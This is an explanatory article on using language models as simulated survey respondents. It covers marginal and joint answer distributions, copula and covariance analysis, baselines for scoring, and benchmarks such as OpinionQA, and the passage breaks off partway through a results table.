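# Making language models reproduce the full pattern of a population's survey answers

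## Surveys, simulated respondents and what it means to match a population

Since about 2022, social scientists have used large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer survey questions in place of people. This appeals to them because interviewing people is slow and expensive. A researcher describes a person to the model, gives it a question from a real survey and records which option it picks. The answers for one described person make a simulated respondent, and a few thousand respondents make a simulated population, or "silicon sample". It is harder to judge whether this population resembles the real one, because the two can match in one respect and differ in another. Most studies have compared how often each answer to each question turns up. Newer studies also test whether the answers go together as they do in real people, for example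 whether the people who distrust parliament are also the people who skip elections.

### The survey table

A survey produces a table with one row for each respondent and one column for each item (a question and its answer options). Other columns hold background facts such as age. Suppose a city asks eight residents whether it should build a tram line and whether it should raise parking fees.

| Respondent | Age | Build the tram? | Raise parking fees? |
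|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Under 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Under 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Under 40 | No | No |
| 5 | 40 or over | Yes | No |
| 6 | 40 or over | No | No |
| 7 | 40 or over | No | No |
| 8 | 40 or over | No | Yes |

The marginal distribution of an item is the share of the population choosing each answer when the item is considered on its own. Here half the residents want the tram and half want higher fees. Pollsters call these whole-sample figures toplines. A crosstab breaks them down by group. In this example, three of the four younger residents and one of the four older ones want the tram.

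The joint distribution gives the share of people choosing each combination of answers.

| | Fees: yes | Fees: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram: yes | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Tram: no | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The marginals are named for their position in the margins of this second table. Adding up the rows and columns of the joint distribution gives the marginals, but the marginals don't determine the joint distribution. Shuffling the fees column among the eight residents, for example, would leave both marginals unchanged but could destroy the link between the two opinions.

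The joint distribution for a real questionnaire is too large to write down. Twenty items with five options each allow 5²⁰ combinations of answers, about 95 trillion, and a sample of a few thousand people includes almost none of them. Researchers therefore study summaries: correlations between pairs of items, factors (a few underlying attitudes that account for many answers), clusters of people who answer alike, and combinations of answers within small sets of items. Together, these summaries make up the joint response structure.

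### Reading an answer from a language model

An LLM assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Researchers turn those probabilities into survey answers in three main ways.

One way to get a distribution of answers from a model is to end the prompt where the answer should begin and read the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the options. If "agree" gets 0.6 and "disagree" 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 75% and 25%. This takes little compute, but a chat model may begin with "My answer is", so its first token is not one of the options. Some commercial services also return only the few most likely tokens, so an option can be missing from the list.

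Another method is to have the model generate answers over many draws or for many described people, then count how often each option appears to get the shares. The answer format usually permits only valid options. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary.

The remaining approach is to ask for the percentages outright, so that the model writes out how likely each option is.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these methods on political surveys from the United States and Germany, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated responses. Generated choices were best overall at predicting individual people's answers, and stated percentages gave consistently good distributions within subgroups. Token probabilities did poorly and were sensitive to the order and labels of the options. When Ahnert and colleagues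 reversed or relabelled the options, the largest models' generated choices still agreed with one another fairly well (0.74 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement for first-token probabilities was only 0.27. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not consistently improve the results.

The methods also differ in their output. A generated choice can go directly into the survey table. Token probabilities and stated percentages give a distribution over the possible answers to one item, so the researcher must still draw an answer for each item to fill a respondent's row. If those draws are independent, only the description of the person connects one answer to another.

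### One item at a time, or the whole questionnaire

The same issue arises in how a researcher presents the items. Write x for the description of the person and y₁, y₂ for the answers to two items. Putting each item in a fresh prompt means that the model never sees the other answer, so the probability of a pair is a simple product:

P(y₁, y₂ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x).

Any link between the items in the finished population must then come from differences between the descriptions. Asking the items in sequence, with earlier answers left in view, changes the second factor to P(y₂ | x, y₁), so the first answer can affect the second. Sending the whole questionnaire in one call has a similar effect, because the model writes its answers one after another and each can depend on the ones before it.

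Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, use life satisfaction and happiness to illustrate the danger of separate prompts. A simulator can get the share of satisfied people and the share of happy people right but fail to make them the same people. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, avoided separate prompts for this reason when they simulated thousands of respondents to a Eurobarometer survey on artificial intelligence. They sent each person's profile and full question set in a single call and received one linked set of answers.

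Convenience supports the same conclusion. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models the profiles of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and asked them sixteen questions about how warmly they felt towards various social groups. The costs per person and total running times for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, were as follows.

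| Way of asking | Calls per person | Input tokens per person | Time for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompt for each item | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| In sequence, earlier answers shown | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Whole questionnaire in one call | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

With the single call, that model's distribution of ratings within subgroups was also about 8% closer to the human distribution than with fresh prompts, but its error for individual people hardly changed. Smaller models followed no common pattern, and one did best with fresh prompts. Kreutner and colleagues scored each item separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether the sixteen ratings were related to one another as they are among actual voters.

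### Steering

By default, a model's answers do not match those of any particular population. Steering is any method that moves them closer to those of a chosen population, and two techniques are the most widely used.

Persona prompting means describing a person or group in the prompt and asking the model to answer as that person or group would. The description can be a single label ("a conservative") or a long profile covering country, age, occupation, money worries and trust in institutions. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with almost any LLM.

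Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on data from the target population. This data can be recorded survey answers, as in Huang and colleagues' work, or text that members of a group wrote. For example, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes OpinionGPT, a model that was trained on posts from Reddit forums and has a separate add-on for each of eleven demographic groups.

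### GPT-3 and the idea of algorithmic fidelity

Much of this practice goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues proposed that GPT-3 contained many biases, each belonging to some part of the human population, and that the right prompt could select among them. Critics of such models had usually described a single overall bias. The study introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background found in human groups.

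"Out of One, Many" sets four criteria for algorithmic fidelity, its term for how well a language model reproduces the response patterns of human groups. Generated answers should pass for human ones. They should let a reader infer the background of the person described in the prompt. They should also follow naturally from that description in form, tone and content. Finally, the relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in comparable human data, which the paper calls pattern correspondence. The paper sets no numerical threshold for any of these criteria.

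Their method began with a correction. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a representative sample, so simply asking GPT-3 how Americans vote would give a skewed result. Argyle and colleagues instead took the backgrounds of real survey participants, wrote each one up as a short first-person backstory and let GPT-3 supply only the missing answer. With V for the vote and B for the backstory, the estimate is

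P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over backstories and P(B) comes from the human survey. The model has to get only the first factor right.

In a first test, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human-written lists.

The vote test used the ANES of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers added up the probabilities of every spelling of each candidate's name. GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012, compared with 0.404 among the human participants. The figures were 0.432 and 0.477 for 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 for 2020. Across individuals, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. These results made the study famous, but the backstories included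 party identification and ideology, which predict most Americans' votes. The correlation was 0.99 or higher among strong partisans, but only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 among pure independents, whose prompts contained no such clue.

The final test came closest to testing the joint distribution. GPT-3 received a real participant's answers to eleven ANES questions in the form of an interview and generated the answer to a twelfth. The researchers then measured the association between items using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The mean difference between the simulated and human values was only −0.026, and item pairs that were weakly associated in the human data were mostly weakly associated in the simulated data too. But in this main analysis, each row of data contained one simulated answer and eleven human ones. Later users of silicon samples have usually had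 the model generate the entire row from a description, which is harder.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. A standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the responses that human raters prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. If 55% of a country supports a policy and 45% opposes it, a model that always answers "support" gives the most common opinion but leaves out the 45% who disagree.

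Their alternative for such cases is distributional pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where M stands for the model, H for the humans, x for the question, y for an answer and g for the group in question. The definition suits simulation and the study of opinion. As Sorensen and colleagues concede, it is a poor guide where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

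They also presented early evidence that alignment training moves models' answers further from the population's. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance between the model's answer distribution and that of the US public (0 would mean identical) rose after alignment training from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The only exception among the models tested was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures matter now mainly because they led researchers to treat steering towards whole distributions as a separate problem.

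The choice of group g matters as much as the formula. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups gets the 50% topline exactly right but both crosstab figures badly wrong. Distributional pluralism also constrains only marginals when it is applied to one question at a time, so a model can satisfy it on every question while combining the answers in ways that no real public does. Williams and colleagues therefore call matching marginals "a low bar for success".

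### Different uses need different kinds of match

The standard that simulated answers should meet depends on what they are for. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues separately assess whether each simulated answer matches the answer given by the person the profile describes, whether the overall distribution has the right centre, spread and shape, and whether relationships such as differences between age groups are preserved. They don't combine these into one score, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, on general attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest error for individual respondents of the four LLMs they tried, but its answers had only 54% of the human spread. GPT-4.1 mini made larger individual errors but kept 85% of the spread.

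Piloting a questionnaire is the least demanding use of simulated respondents, because mistakes at this stage do little harm as long as people answer the final version. Argyle and colleagues suggested using simulated respondents to test wordings and identify promising relationships before paying for human respondents. Generating the word lists for their first test cost $29.

Errors matter much more in polling, since the percentages are themselves the product and readers want them by party, race and age. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, report the Pew Research Center's conclusion that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) has proposed, in a draft professional code, that the words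 "poll" and "survey" should not describe AI-generated data. Ricottone (2026), in reading notes on AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), records that substituting simulated respondents for real ones carries the greatest risk of the uses considered, and that their ability to reproduce correlations remains an open question. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, attributes the difficulty to the difference between forecasting and measuring. An election forecaster may use any model that predicts the count, but someone claiming to measure what the public thinks needs a reason to believe that the numbers come from the public.

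Ranking product ideas by average appeal needs little more than good marginals. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test of this kind by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, covering 57 surveys and 9,300 human respondents. The simulated consumers reached about 90% of human survey reliability on stated intentions, not actual purchases. Setting a price also requires the right relationship between answers. Huang and colleagues estimated demand from each simulated customer's answers about how often they buy small treats and the price range of their last purchase. If frequent buyers spend little in the simulation but freely in reality, the shop will choose the wrong price even if both marginals are exact.

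## Why matching every question separately leaves the joint pattern open

When a simulated population has the right share of people giving each answer to every question, probability theory limits how wrong its combinations of answers can be. The theory also predicts which errors a language model is likely to make under each way of asking.

### What two toplines allow

Suppose 60% of a town's residents support a tram line and 70% support a new library. At most 60% can support both, since only tram supporters can count. At least 30% must support both: 40% oppose the tram and 30% oppose the library, so people who oppose one or the other make up no more than 70% of the town. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two items with yes-shares p and q,

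max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(yes to both) ≤ min(p, q).

If the two opinions have nothing to do with each other, the share is p × q, or 42%. The correlation between the items follows from the same share:

r = (P(yes to both) − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

With these toplines the denominator is about 0.224, which gives the correlations in the last row of the table.

| | Least overlap | No relationship | Greatest overlap |
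|---|---|---|---|
| Tram and library | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Tram only | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Library only | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Neither | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Correlation | −0.53 | 0 | 0.80 |

A pollster would report the same two percentages in all three cases, but the share of tram supporters who also want the library ranges from half, with the least overlap, to all, with the greatest. Anyone planning a joint campaign would need to know that share.

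The marginals do restrict the correlation somewhat. It can't reach 1 here because more people want the library than the tram. For the same reason, a simulator with poor marginals may be unable to reproduce the human correlation. If a real population splits evenly on each of two items and the simulator moves only one of them to 90% yes, the simulated correlation cannot exceed 0.33.

The more items a survey has, the less of the joint distribution its marginals determine. Describing the joint distribution of twenty yes/no items takes 1,048,575 independent numbers. The marginals provide 20 of these, and the overlaps between all pairs of items provide another 190. Because many joint distributions fit the same marginals, Huang and colleagues can correct a simulated population's marginals by reweighting whole questionnaires, without changing any individual answer.

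### Sklar's theorem and the Gaussian copula

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution splits into its marginals and a function called a copula. The copula describes how people's ranks on the different items go together, for example whether those who trust parliament most also trust the courts most. The split works in reverse too: joining any copula to any set of marginals gives a valid joint distribution. Perfect marginals are therefore compatible with every possible copula. (Survey answers add a complication. Because many people tie on a five-point scale, several copulas can produce the same table of answers.)

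The Gaussian copula is a simple and common choice. It creates a respondent as follows:

1. Draw one number for each item from a set of bell curves, which have correlations estimated from human data.
2. Convert each number to a percentile.
3. Look up the answer at that percentile in the item's human marginal.

If 60% of people support the tram, every percentile above 40 becomes a yes. This guarantees the correct marginals. The correlations between the bell curves carry over to the answers but weaken, because cutting a continuous number into a few categories discards information. A correlation of 0.36 between two evenly split yes/no items requires a correlation of about 0.54 between the bell curves.

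*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) uses a Gaussian copula as a baseline for language models on two 100-item questionnaires. This copula is fairly easy to beat, for two reasons. First, its bell-curve correlations are estimated from answers already sorted into categories, which weakens them, and sorting the simulated answers into categories weakens them again. For two evenly split yes/no items, a correlation of 0.36 in the human data would fall to about 0.23 in the simulated data. Second, the options of unordered items, such as religion, are ranked by their code numbers, so the copula can miss real links between these items and others.

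Even a well-fitted Gaussian copula captures only relationships between pairs of items. Imagine a population answering three yes/no items. One quarter says yes only to the first item, one quarter only to the second, one quarter only to the third, and the last quarter says yes to all three. Half the population says yes to each item, and no two items are correlated. A Gaussian copula fitted to these people would treat the items as independent and spread its simulated respondents evenly over all eight combinations of answers. Half of the simulated respondents would have a combination that nobody in the population has.

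In real surveys, the relationships between answers also vary between people, though rarely so neatly. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) draw on a long-standing finding from political science in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, which they trace to Philip Converse in 1964. Opinions on different issues fit together mainly among people who follow politics closely, while most citizens form their views issue by issue. A Gaussian copula has only one strength of association for each pair of items, so it can't represent a different strength in each group.

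### Where simulated correlations come from

The Fréchet bounds show what is possible. To predict what a language model will do, it helps to split the relationship between two answers according to its source. Covariance measures how far two answers rise and fall together, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. With X for the description in the prompt and Y₁ and Y₂ for the answers, the law of total covariance is

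Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X)] + Cov(E[Y₁ | X], E[Y₂ | X]).

The first term is the average relationship between answers to the two items among simulated people who share a description. The second comes from differences between descriptions. For example, if conservatives tend to give lower answers than liberals on both items, the items will correlate across the whole population.

Kumagae and Kaneko point out that most earlier studies asked each question in a fresh prompt. This sets the first term to zero, so all correlation in the simulated population has to come from the second term.

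A two-party example shows how sensitive that term is. Suppose half the population belongs to party A and half to party B. For each of two policies, 80% of party A and 20% of party B support it, and within each party the two opinions are unrelated. Each party's average lies 0.3 from the overall average of 0.5, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The variance of an evenly split yes/no item is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. If a model exaggerates the difference between the parties, giving 95% and 5% support, the covariance rises to 0.45² = 0.2025 and the correlation to 0.81.

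| | Support in party A | Support in party B | Topline for each policy | Support exactly one policy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description omits party | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| True population | 80% | 20% | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Exaggerated parties | 95% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 0.81 |

The toplines are identical in every row, so checking them would not catch the mistake. But the share of people who support one policy and oppose the other falls from about a third of the population to a tenth, and these may be the people a campaign most wants to study. In this example the correlation equals the square of the gap between the parties (0.6² and 0.9²), so overstating the gap by half more than doubles the correlation.

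A crosstab by party would reveal this error. Bang and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that toplines and crosstabs carry no information about how items depend on one another. If support is 80% in one party and 20% in the other, the Fréchet bounds applied within each party put the overall correlation between 0.20 and 1, whereas the toplines alone would allow anything from −1 to 1. The crosstabs still leave the correlation within each party largely open, and separate prompts set that correlation to zero.

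### Too little correlation and too much

The same formula therefore predicts two opposite errors. In one, correlations are too weak, which happens when the descriptions omit whatever links people's answers and the model is asked one item at a time. Suppose that within each party the two opinions have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because some members trust the government more than others do. The correlation in the whole population is then 0.52. A simulator that is given each person's party and gets every crosstab right, but is asked the items separately, will produce a correlation of only 0.36. If the descriptions give only age, and age is unrelated to party, it will produce a correlation of zero.

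Bang and colleagues measured this shortfall on three US surveys. They built a sampler with no language model that drew each person's answer to each question independently, using the human percentages for that person's party. Its average absolute correlation between different issues was 49%, 66% and 45% of the human level. Part of this was chance, since the sampler still reached 37%, 40% and 16% when it used only the toplines, which made its true correlations zero. With a few hundred respondents, random correlations are seldom exactly zero, and they don't cancel out when their absolute values are averaged.

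*The Average Patient* (2026), a study of language models that play psychiatric patients, explains the problem of thin descriptions in terms of bits of information. Simulated people can differ only through information from their descriptions or through randomness in individual answers. A description that names one of four severity levels carries at most two bits, enough to distinguish four kinds of patient. Any further variety has to come from randomness, and when each item has its own prompt, the randomness in one answer is independent of the randomness in the others.

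Correlations are too strong when the model turns a description into a stereotype. Bang and colleagues gave two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and asked each item in a separate prompt. Correlations between different issues were 1.6 to 3.2 times the human level, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 1.8 times the human gap. Because the items were asked separately, the excess must come from the descriptions. Correcting the toplines helped little. On a survey about climate, taxes and other policies, the correlations were still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma.

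Descriptions matter so much partly because models give very similar answers when the description stays the same. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) drew 20 answers to one item about dislike of change for each of 30 people, using 31 models. The answers for a single description had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points, compared with 0.83 across the 30 real people. Almost all the spread between simulated respondents therefore came from the descriptions.

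Adding randomness increases the variance of each answer without adding covariance, so it pulls every correlation towards zero. In the exaggerated two-party population, replacing a random third of the answers with coin flips brings support back to 80% and 20% and the correlation back to 0.36. This makes a one-off survey look perfect, but a simulated person who answers the questions again will often change sides for no reason. Noise also blurs the pattern of correlations when the model does not start from an exaggerated version of the right one. *The Average Patient* compared the correlations between depression symptoms in simulated and real respondents who had the same total score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their patterns agreed at 0.13 to 0.61, depending on the model. Adding enough independent noise to make the simulated patients as varied as real people reduced agreement to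 between 0.01 and 0.12.

Showing the model its earlier answers, or asking for the whole questionnaire in one call, means the first term of the formula can contribute again. The formula does not determine that term's sign or size, but there is reason to expect it to be too large, because language models learn to produce coherent text. After a liberal answer on taxes, a liberal answer on climate is the natural continuation, and the model may follow this pattern more consistently than people do. Combined with a stereotyped description, this would push correlations further above the human level.

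The most extreme result in Bang and colleagues' study fits the prediction. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a person's items in one call, and its correlations between different issues were 4.65 times the human level. But the other two models also differed from it in having a smaller gap between the parties (GPT-6.1-Sol's was 2.23 times the human gap), so we can't tell how much the single call contributed. A clean test would give the same model the same descriptions and compare asking all items in one call with asking them in separate calls. Kreutner and colleagues ran such an experiment but scored each item separately.

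Earlier answers can also supply links that a thin description lacks. Kumagae and Kaneko normally showed each model up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers. When they showed all of them, the simulated people's full sets of answers moved closer to those of real people for all six models on both surveys. Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on survey data, found that answering in sequence improved the relationships between items but usually made the marginals worse. Separate and linked questions therefore produce different errors, and which works better depends on the descriptions and the model.

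### Giving a score a meaning

To measure these errors, researchers often calculate the correlation between every pair of items in the human data, do the same for the simulated data, and then correlate the two lists. A score of 0.4 means little unless it is compared with scores from data of known quality.

The simplest baseline is human data with each column shuffled separately, which preserves only the marginals. Williams and colleagues scored data shuffled this way at −0.004, so any clearly positive score on their measure reflects some real structure.

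Shuffling is also a good way to test the score itself. If human data score as well after shuffling as before, the score can't detect the joint pattern. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that this happens with scores based on correlations between group averages when answers are shuffled within each group. *The Average Patient* proves something similar for two other measures. The average difference between two respondents, summed over the items, depends only on how often people choose each answer. A classifier that weighs each item separately does no better than chance at telling real from simulated respondents if the distributions of single items match. As an illustration, the study generated questionnaires from a statistical model with one underlying trait. These varied as much as real questionnaires and were as hard to tell from them as a second human sample was, but their correlations matched the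 human pattern less closely than those of real samples did.

A researcher can also shuffle the simulated answers. This keeps the simulator's own marginals, including their errors, and isolates what its links between items contribute. *The Average Patient* did the equivalent for 17 models by generating answers from each model's item distributions at each total score, with no further links between items. The agreement between these unlinked answers and the human pattern ranged from −0.02 to 0.35. It could be above zero because fixing the total creates correlations by itself: when one symptom is higher, others have to be lower. Eleven of the 17 models did clearly better than their own unlinked version, but 16 did worse than samples of real people, which reached 0.53 to 0.77.

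Drawing each answer independently from the human marginals shows how well a simulated population can score when it matches the percentages for every question and nothing else. A language model that scores no better has shown no practical advantage over a list of those percentages. Its marginals may still be the reason, especially if the score compares whole sets of answers and so mixes errors in the marginals with errors in how answers go together. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore also scored their models after correcting each question's distribution. Bang and colleagues set a higher standard by drawing from the percentages within each party. To beat that baseline, a model has to reproduce more than the known differences between parties.

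The Gaussian copula sets a still higher baseline by adding the human pairwise relationships. Every model in Kumagae and Kaneko's study fell short of it, so each matched the human answers less well than toplines and a correlation table would. The comparison favors the copula, because fitting it requires human answers to the same questions. The copula is therefore useful for judging a simulation, but it can't replace one when a survey contains new questions. Fitting and testing a copula on the same people would give it a further advantage, so Kumagae and Kaneko also fitted theirs to separate respondents, and the language models still did worse.

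The split-half ceiling is at the other end of the scale. Researchers randomly divide the human sample into two halves and score one against the other. Both halves come from the same population, so any difference between them is sampling noise, and we have no reason to expect a simulator to score higher. Williams and colleagues' ceiling was 0.999, because averaging over large groups removes most of the noise.

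Correlations between individual answers in small samples are much noisier. On their 14-item policy survey, Bang and colleagues found a total correlation error of 1.10 between two human samples, which is the lowest error a simulator could be expected to reach. Independent draws from the party percentages had an error of 1.97. A simulator with an error of 1.5 would therefore have closed a little over half of the gap between those two figures, even though 1.5 looks far from zero.

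Such comparisons are fair only between samples of equal size. Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far real respondents were from their nearest simulated counterpart, on a scale where another human sample scores 1 and higher is worse. On one survey, independent draws scored 1.161 with 100 simulated people for every 100 real ones and 1.003 with 10,000, only because a larger sample is more likely to contain someone similar. Using a split-half ceiling also means treating the human survey as the truth. If the survey reached too few young people, both halves will have too few, and a simulator can approach the ceiling while reproducing that error.

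## Benchmarks that compare answers one question at a time

The first large benchmarks for simulated opinion compared only marginals, the distributions of answers to individual questions. For each of hundreds of survey questions, researchers measured the distance between the model's answer distribution and a human one, then averaged the distances. The scores depend heavily on how researchers obtain the model's distribution, and even on the order in which the prompt lists the options.

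### Three measures of distance

Suppose 40% of a country's adults strongly oppose a new tax, 30% somewhat oppose it, 20% somewhat support it and 10% strongly support it. Two simulators produce 20% strong opponents instead of 40%. Simulator A puts the missing 20% in "somewhat oppose", while simulator B puts them in "strongly support".

| | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Somewhat support | Strongly support | Total variation | Wasserstein (scaled) | Jensen-Shannon |
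|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real adults | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator A | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Simulator B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

It equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical. That share is 20% for both simulators, although B's error is clearly worse.

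Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers have to move. For ordered options one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares:

W(p, q) = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|,

where Pₖ is the share choosing option k or any option before it. Simulator A's cumulative shares differ from the real ones only at the first option, so W = 0.2. Simulator B's fall short by 20 points at each of the first three options, so W = 0.6. Dividing by the number of options minus one, here 3, puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure makes sense only when the options have an order, which rules out questions such as religion.

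Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with m, the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ).

For simulator A, the two KL terms are 0.042 and 0.044, and the square root of their average is 0.21. Simulator B scores higher, at 0.25, because tripling a 10% option is a larger proportional change than raising a 30% option to 50%. The order of the options does not affect either score.

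### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions, with separate human answer distributions for 60 US demographic groups. They took each model's answer distribution from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters and compared it with the human distributions using Wasserstein distance, which suits Pew's mostly ordered answer scales.

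The models' answers differed from those of US groups about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models without human-feedback training came closest to lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents. The models poorly matched the answers of people aged 65 or over and widowed people. Human-feedback training moved the models' answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy groups. It also narrowed the answers so much that a model could give more than 99% of its probability to one option. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only slightly.

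*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions that people in a country answered. One Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and a written set of principles, was tested in three ways: with the plain question, with a request to answer as someone from a named country would, and with the question translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

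When the prompt contained only the question, the model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions made little difference, and questions asked in Russian still got answers closer to American than to Russian opinion. Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards that country's, but sometimes far past them. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42.1% consider it acceptable. By default the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. Asked to answer as a Russian, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. The average score improved because the model's stereotyped answers happened to be closer to Russian opinion than its default answers on most questions.

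The same study found that the model's answers were concentrated on one option even where countries disagree sharply. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned 1.35% to "a strong economy", compared with 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia.

### How training narrows the answers

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and found no strong effect on which countries the model's answers resembled. This is consistent with the narrowing, since a model can become more certain of an answer without changing which answer it prefers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models only before and after alignment training, so their figures don't show which stage moves the answers away from the public's.

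In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured the effect at successive stages of training. They asked models to draw from five simple distributions given in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B, and repeated each request 200 times. OLMo-2, whose developers have released every intermediate version, had a mean total variation of 0.236 before any instruction training. This rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

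Human feedback is only part of the cause, because Mistral 7B went from 0.20 to 0.45 although its developers describe no human-feedback stage. Extra training alone doesn't explain the worse scores either. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code scored 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203, while the instruction-trained version scored 0.540. The original models were also unreliable, and each failed on both targets with five unequal options.

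On survey questions, the result is a simulated person who nearly always gives the same answer. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions with six attributes and asked each question 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. A description with six attributes fits many thousands of people who disagree with one another, yet the model gives them all the same opinion. The consistency would not be a fault if the model were simulating one particular person, since real people often repeat their answers too.

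Raising the temperature can't fix this. Temperature divides the gaps between the options' log-probabilities, and on some of the simple targets the gap between the top two options exceeded 14. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

### Stating a distribution and simulating one

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) suspected that some of the poor scores came from how researchers had read the models' answers. Their benchmark varies the questions, the steering and how the model expresses a distribution, and scores the results by total variation.

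The questions came from three sources. The first set was 100 contentious OpinionQA questions, with answers for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. The second was 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagree most. For the third, 346 crowd workers rated how likely they were to read books from a *New York Times* list of 235 titles. Taste in books reflects politics only indirectly, so these questions test whether steering works beyond familiar political opinions. About 18 people from each group rated each book, so the human percentages are rough. If those 18 were a random sample, even a perfect prediction of the group's true distribution would differ from the recorded one by about 0.16 on average.

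Persona steering named the group and asked the model to simulate the group's answer. Few-shot steering added the group's real answer distributions on the five most similar questions. The model then gave its distribution as probabilities of the option letters, a string of 30 simulated answers, or stated percentages. The table gives the distance from the human answers, averaged over the datasets, groups and both kinds of steering.

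| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
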